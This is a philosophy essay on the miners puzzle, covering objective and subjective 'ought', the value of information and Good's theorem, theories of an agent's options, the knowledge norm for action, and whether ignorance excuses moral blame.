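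Objectivism makes better sense of advice than subjectivism does. Suppose a man who knows where the miners are tells the rescuer, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to disagree with her, even though she was right about what her own evidence supports. A subjectivist might answer that his words give her new evidence and so change what she ought to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that he would then not be disagreeing with her. And if she had good reason to distrust him, she would not learn from him where the miners are, but he could still rationally believe that she ought to block shaft A.

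Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective one. Kolodny and MacFarlane think two senses would not be enough. Imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows that, if the rescuer leaves both shafts open, a wall will collapse and send all the water into shaft B. The adviser also knows that blocking shaft A would now result in exactly one death wherever the miners are. "You ought to block shaft A" is good advice. Blocking A is the best action given what the adviser knows, but not given all the facts or given what the rescuer knew.

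Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to revise logic. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A, and that if they are in B, she ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that there is a shaft she ought to block. Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that this follows, because they think "if p then q" and "p" do not always imply "q" when q is about what someone ought to do.

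Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks we can keep ordinary logic and reject those two conditionals. If the rescuer blocks shaft A and then learns that the miners were there, she should be glad but still think she took an irresponsible risk. He explains the conditionals' appeal by reading them as claims about what would be best, not about what she ought to do. He admits that other cases support the opposite view. Oedipus had excellent evidence that the man he killed was not his father, but when he learned the truth he judged that he had acted wrongly.

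Andrić also argues from blame. We would blame the rescuer for gambling with ten lives, even if the gamble succeeded. If people deserve blame only for doing what they ought not to do, then she ought not to have gambled.

In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham gives objectivists a way to resist Andrić's argument. Chen can help Gomez look for a wallet by switching on a light. All her evidence indicates that the switch is harmless, but somebody has connected it to a bomb that will kill twenty people. An objectivist can say that flipping the switch is wrong but that Chen is blameless, like someone who takes a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. Chen would even deserve blame for *not* flipping it, because as far as she knows she would be refusing to help for no reason. If so, people can deserve blame for doing what they ought to do, and Andrić's argument fails.

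Graham can therefore agree with Andrić about whom to blame while disagreeing about which actions to call wrong. He resists the suggestion that they are using "wrong" in two senses, because a conscientious person who asks "what would it be wrong for me to do?" is asking a single question. But a conscientious rescuer would block neither shaft, even though she knows that another action would be better given the facts. That is hard to explain if her question is only about the facts. We should use the agent's information to assess how well it chose, and the facts to assess the outcome or decide what to tell it.

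An agent's information might mean its beliefs or its evidence. If the rescuer is convinced that the miners are in shaft A because she dreamed it, blocking A is best given her beliefs, but blocking neither shaft is best given her evidence. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, prefers to judge choices by beliefs and to criticise unreasonable beliefs separately, so on his view the rescuer chose sensibly but was unreasonably confident.

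### What information is worth

A strategy can include finding out more before acting, but this is not always worthwhile. If the rescuer could find out for certain where the miners are, she would save ten instead of nine, so the value of finding out is one additional life saved.

Suppose she has a test that identifies the correct shaft 80 percent of the time, whichever shaft the miners are in. Following it saves eight miners on average, fewer than the nine she saves by blocking neither shaft, so she should ignore the test. If the test is right with probability q, following it saves 10q miners on average, so she should follow it only if q is above 90 percent. At 95 percent, for example, following it saves an average of 9.5.

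The threshold depends on how many miners the safe option saves. If blocking neither shaft saved only seven, using the 80 percent test would save one more miner on average, the same gain that certainty brings in the original case.

Two tests that are worthless alone can also be valuable together. Suppose the rescuer has two independent tests, each right 80 percent of the time. They agree in 68 percent of cases, and when they do, they are right about 94 percent of the time. If she follows them when they agree and blocks neither shaft when they don't, she saves an average of 9.28 miners.

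The number of bits of information the rescuer gets does not measure how useful it is to her. The 80 percent test supplies about 0.28 bits about where the miners are. Suppose instead that she listens at shaft A. If the miners are there, she has a 40 percent chance of hearing them tap on the rock, and she never hears tapping from an empty shaft. Listening supplies only 0.24 bits, but it is more useful because it sometimes makes her sure enough to change what she does. If she hears tapping, which has a 20 percent chance overall, she blocks shaft A and saves ten miners. Otherwise she blocks neither shaft and saves nine, so she saves 9.2 on average.

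In every one of these examples, the information either helps or makes no difference. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general: on certain assumptions, free information never lowers the value an agent can expect from its decision. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits the result to L. J. Savage (1954). If P(e) is the agent's credence that the result of a test will be e, and V(a|e) is the expected value of action a given that result, then

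Σₑ P(e) maxₐ V(a|e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) V(a|e).

The left side is the value the agent can expect if it sees the result before choosing, and the right side is the value it can expect if it chooses now. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that sees the result can still do whatever it would have done without seeing the result. For the rescuer, the right side is 9, and the left side is 10 for a perfect test and 9 for the 80 percent test.

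Graves extends the theorem to evidence that leaves an agent unsure what it has learned, such as a faint sound that was probably tapping. But the theorem depends on several assumptions, and information can do harm when they fail.

The information must be free. If a perfect test takes so long that one miner drowns before it finishes, the rescuer saves nine, the same as if she had acted at once. Learning the result must also not change the value of any action. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, you prefer a crime novel to a biography because you enjoy suspense. If you find out for free who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and you have to settle for the biography.

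As Skyrms spells out, the agent must also be certain that it will update its credences correctly on what it learns and then choose the best action by its new credences. His prisoner of Khan fails the first requirement, because he expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. His compulsive loser fails the second, because he updates correctly and then picks the worst action.

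More ordinary doubts have the same effect. Suppose the rescuer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that, under stress, she would treat the 80 percent test as conclusive. She can then expect to save 8.5 miners if she hears the result and nine if she covers her ears. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that we have good reasons to be uncertain about how we will update our beliefs, and concludes that rationality can require an agent to refuse free and relevant information.

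*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions. The agent's choice must not affect how probable the different situations are, and its credences must obey certain mathematical rules. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that gathering information can make things worse because of how other people respond to it. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to agents whose credences are imprecise, such as "between 30 and 60 percent", on the plausible existing theories of how such agents decide.

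### Which options to judge an agent by

The calculations above assume that the rescuer has three options. If "block the shaft the miners are in" were a fourth, it would be the best, because it is certain to save ten. She could do it, in the sense that she could pile the sandbags in the right place. A theory of good choice has to explain why we should not judge her choice against that option.

Hedden observes that we can calculate an expected value for any event at all, including somebody's having discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Nobody ought to bring that about now, because nobody can. He proposes that a theory of options should meet three conditions:

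- The agent is able to take each of its options.
- The agent believes that it is able to take each of them.
- Any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

His main example is Jane, a hiker who reaches a fast, thigh-deep creek. She can cross it, and crossing would be better than turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back is worth 6, and being swept away is worth −100. If crossing is an option, its expected value is 10, because the calculation assumes that she gets across and so ignores the risk that she tries and fails. If the option is *deciding* to cross, and her credence that she would succeed is 0.9, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she should turn back.

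To support the third condition, Hedden gives Jane a double who has the same beliefs and desires but would not get across. If options depended on actual abilities, Jane ought to cross and her double ought to turn back. Neither could know which she ought to do, and it would be odd to criticise only Jane if both turned back.

Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make now. He thinks the agent's mental state alone determines which decisions these are. On Michael Bratman's view, for example, you can decide to do anything unless you believe you would fail to do it if you decided to.

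Hedden applies this to a professor invited to write an article. The best thing would be to accept and write it, but he believes that if he accepts he will never write it, which would be worst of all. It seems that he ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write. On Bratman's view, he cannot now decide to accept and write, because he believes he would not carry out this decision, so declining is his best option. We can still criticise him for his weak will, or for having poor evidence of it. Similarly, because Fred was convinced that he could never bring himself to turn the valve, turning it was not one of his options in Hedden's sense, and we can criticise only his conviction.

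Hedden presents his theory as a correction to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, who he says counted anything an agent is able to do as an option. *What are our options? (again)* replies that he has misread them, and the passages Hedden quotes support this reply. Jeffrey described an option, to a first approximation, as something the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. On that description, crossing the creek is not an option for Jane, because she cannot be sure of crossing it just by wishing to.

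Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, makes a more damaging objection, which is that Hedden's first and third conditions together leave everyone with no options:

1. For any agent, there could be a double in exactly the same mental state who is about to die, perhaps under a bus it has not seen.
2. The double will not live long enough to do anything, because even making a decision takes time.
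3. So by the first condition, the double has no options.
4. By the third condition, or a version that covers the agent's whole mental state, the original agent has no options either.

One condition must be rejected, and Koon keeps the first because without it we could blame people for failing to cure cancer last week. An agent's options are therefore "external" in his sense: they depend partly on facts outside its mind.

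Hedden considered a related case in which a demon would strike you down if you were about to make a certain decision. He suggested that the demands of rationality do not apply to you in this case. In Koon's counterexample, a man can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from choosing the woodchipper but would not otherwise interfere. He buys lottery tickets. Although the angel has removed one of his options, it has not changed anything in his mind, and we can still criticise him for not investing.

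Koon suggests that external options are complete combinations of the smallest movements an agent can consciously control, including uses of mental faculties, so they need not be large outward actions like crossing a creek. On his theory, Jane's options would include stepping into the water with her left foot first, which is much closer to Hedden's "deciding to cross" than to "crossing". The two theories differ on what makes something an option, but on both, we should judge Jane by what she set out to do, not by whether she would have reached the far bank.

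### Acting only on what one knows

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued in 2008 that an agent should treat something as a reason for acting only if the agent knows it. Their principle explains a common mistake about lotteries. Suppose you have one of 10,000 tickets for a $5,000 prize, and you decide to sell it for a penny because it will lose. This is bad reasoning, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, the fault is that you do not know the ticket will lose, even though it almost certainly will.

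One problem for the principle is that people often act well on beliefs that fall just short of knowledge. Suppose the rescuer sees the miners in shaft A on a normally reliable live camera. The camera has frozen on yesterday's picture, but by chance the miners are in shaft A today as well. Her belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge because it is true by luck. Yet blocking shaft A was surely the right decision. A defender of the principle can say that she violated it but has a good excuse, much as Graham says that Chen acted wrongly but blamelessly. However, we would have wanted an excuse from her if she had looked at the screen and left the shaft open instead.

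Decisions under uncertainty are another problem. If a test that is right 95 percent of the time indicates that the miners are in shaft A, the rescuer should block it, although she does not know that they are there. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that she knows they are 95 percent likely to be there, and can act on that. This reply works when an agent knows the odds, but often an agent has to act with only a credence that fits its evidence reasonably well.

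Hawthorne and Stanley also held that if your choice depends on whether something is true, knowing that it is true is enough for you to act on it. Jessica Brown's counterexample, also from 2008, is a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. The surgeon should still check the notes before she operates. If she is wrong about such things once in 10,000 operations, a one-minute check is worth making as long as removing the wrong kidney is more than 10,000 times as bad as a minute's delay.

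Expected value is a better standard for judging a choice than the knowledge principle. Both rule out the mistake about the lottery ticket, but expected value also gives the right answers about the frozen camera, the 95 percent test and the surgeon. The knowledge principle is still a useful rule for deciding what to take for granted.

### When ignorance excuses

Someone who made a bad choice may not deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that philosophers usually recognise two conditions for deserving praise or blame for an action. The control condition requires the agent to have had enough control over the action. The epistemic condition concerns what the agent knew or believed about the action and its consequences.

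Chen's case suggests that control and blameworthiness are distinct. Leaving the switch alone was a strategy certain to keep the bomb from going off, and she could easily have followed it. In that sense, she controlled whether the twenty people lived. But she does not deserve blame, because she had no idea that their lives depended on the switch.

Most philosophers treat the epistemic and control conditions as separate, but the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists several who make the epistemic condition part of control, including Alfred Mele, Neil Levy, and Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless. They can do this because they mean more by control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes one such conception as the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Chen could have left the switch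 alone, but the bomb could not have been her reason, so she lacked control in this sense. Other philosophers deny that responsibility has a distinct epistemic condition. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, argues against both groups.

### The regress argument

Ignorance does not always excuse an agent. Suppose a pilot begins to take off without realising that she hasn't released the gust lock, a device that holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still. If she is unaware of this because she skipped the checklist, we would normally blame her.

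Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that such blame is much harder to justify than it looks. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who does wrong without realising that it is wrong deserves blame for it only if she deserves blame for her ignorance.
2. We cannot choose directly what to believe, so she deserves blame for her ignorance only if she deserves blame for something earlier that caused it or let it continue.
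3. Either she realised at the time that the earlier act was wrong, or she did not. If she did not, steps 1 and 2 apply to it as well.
4. So all blame must trace back to an act that the agent consciously believed to be wrong when she did it.

A pilot who skips a checklist may be thinking about the weather and not realise she is doing anything wrong. We then have to look for an earlier fault, perhaps that she didn't take a training session seriously, and ask whether she realised that was wrong.

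Zimmerman and Levy think such chains rarely end in a knowing wrong, because people seldom choose to stay ignorant while consciously believing that they shouldn't. If they are right, most blame is a mistake. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever tell whether a chain ends in a knowing wrong. A person who knowingly does wrong looks much like someone who loses confidence at the last moment and talks himself into thinking that what he wants to do is acceptable. Even he may not be able to tell which he did.

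The conclusion is most disturbing when the ignorance is about morality. Rosen thinks moral ignorance excuses in the same way as factual ignorance, such as ignorance of a gust lock. In 1942, German policemen shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in Poland. On his view, if some of these men sincerely believed they were doing nothing wrong, they would deserve blame only if their ignorance traced back to something they knew to be wrong.

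One response is to drop the requirement that the belief be conscious. Ishtiyaque Haji describes Tara, who is drinking her third gin and tonic. She believes she should not get drunk, and would say so if asked, but the thought does not cross her mind. Haji thinks she may deserve blame. Levy answers that we can fairly expect people to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and that Tara cannot reason from a belief she is not thinking of at the time. Even if Haji is right, his view does not apply to a pilot who has no belief, conscious or not, that the lock is on.

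### Whether a capacity to know better is enough

A more thorough reply rejects step 1. On this view, an agent can deserve blame for acting in ignorance if she had the capacity to know better, even if she never knowingly did wrong. George Sher calls this "responsibility without awareness". The pilot had the training, the eyesight and the time to notice the lock, so blaming her doesn't require finding an earlier act that she knew was wrong.

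We can define a capacity more precisely, as we can a claim of control, by specifying the circumstances and the reliability required. If the pilot notices an engaged gust lock on 999 flights in 1,000, she clearly has the capacity to notice it. A passenger who takes over in an emergency and has never heard of gust locks lacks that capacity.

But a defender of the capacity view has to explain why it is fair to expect the pilot to use a capacity when nothing prompts her to use it. On the one flight in 1,000 when she fails to notice, something has interfered with a normally reliable process, and she has no sign of it. She is like Nash when he misses a free throw. Levy would say that no reasoning available to her at that moment would have led her to look at the lock.

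In *On a neglected feature of moral agency*, Barber (2021) argues that philosophers have been wrong to study control and knowledge separately, because each increases the other. What an agent knows, and what she can find out, increases her control in a sense that matters to responsibility. She can also use her control over her actions to gain knowledge.

The pilot's case supports him. Before she looks at the lock, she has a strategy that is certain to deal with it, which is to check the lock and release it if it is on. She has this strategy because she can move her eyes and hands and knows what to check. Her ability to find out whether the lock is on therefore gives her control over whether she takes off with it on, even when she fails to check. Fred had no control over the reactor because he had no way of finding out the code in time.

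However, the capacity to find out cannot be enough for blame. Chen could have unscrewed the cover of the light switch and found the wires to the bomb. We do not blame her for failing to, because she had no reason to look. Hardly any light switches set off bombs, and checking them all would leave little time for anything else. The pilot's evidence did give her reason to check, since gust locks are often on before a flight, checking takes a few seconds, and a mistake can be fatal. On a reasonable version of the capacity view, then, people are to blame for their ignorance only when their own evidence made it worth finding out. Rosen and Zimmerman would still ask whether the pilot realised at the time that checking was worthwhile. But she could have worked that out from what she already knew, and we routinely expect people to draw such simple conclusions.

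Barber's argument is less convincing when applied to moral knowledge. If the pilot learns that the lock is on, she can do something she could not reliably do before. If a policeman at Józefów had come to see that the killing was wrong, he would have gained a reason to lower his gun, but he was already able to lower it. Supporters of the regress argument claim that moral ignorance excuses partly because it takes away control. That is true only in the richer sense of control, which includes the ability to act for the right reasons, because the policeman's ignorance did not reduce his control over whether the person in front of him lived.
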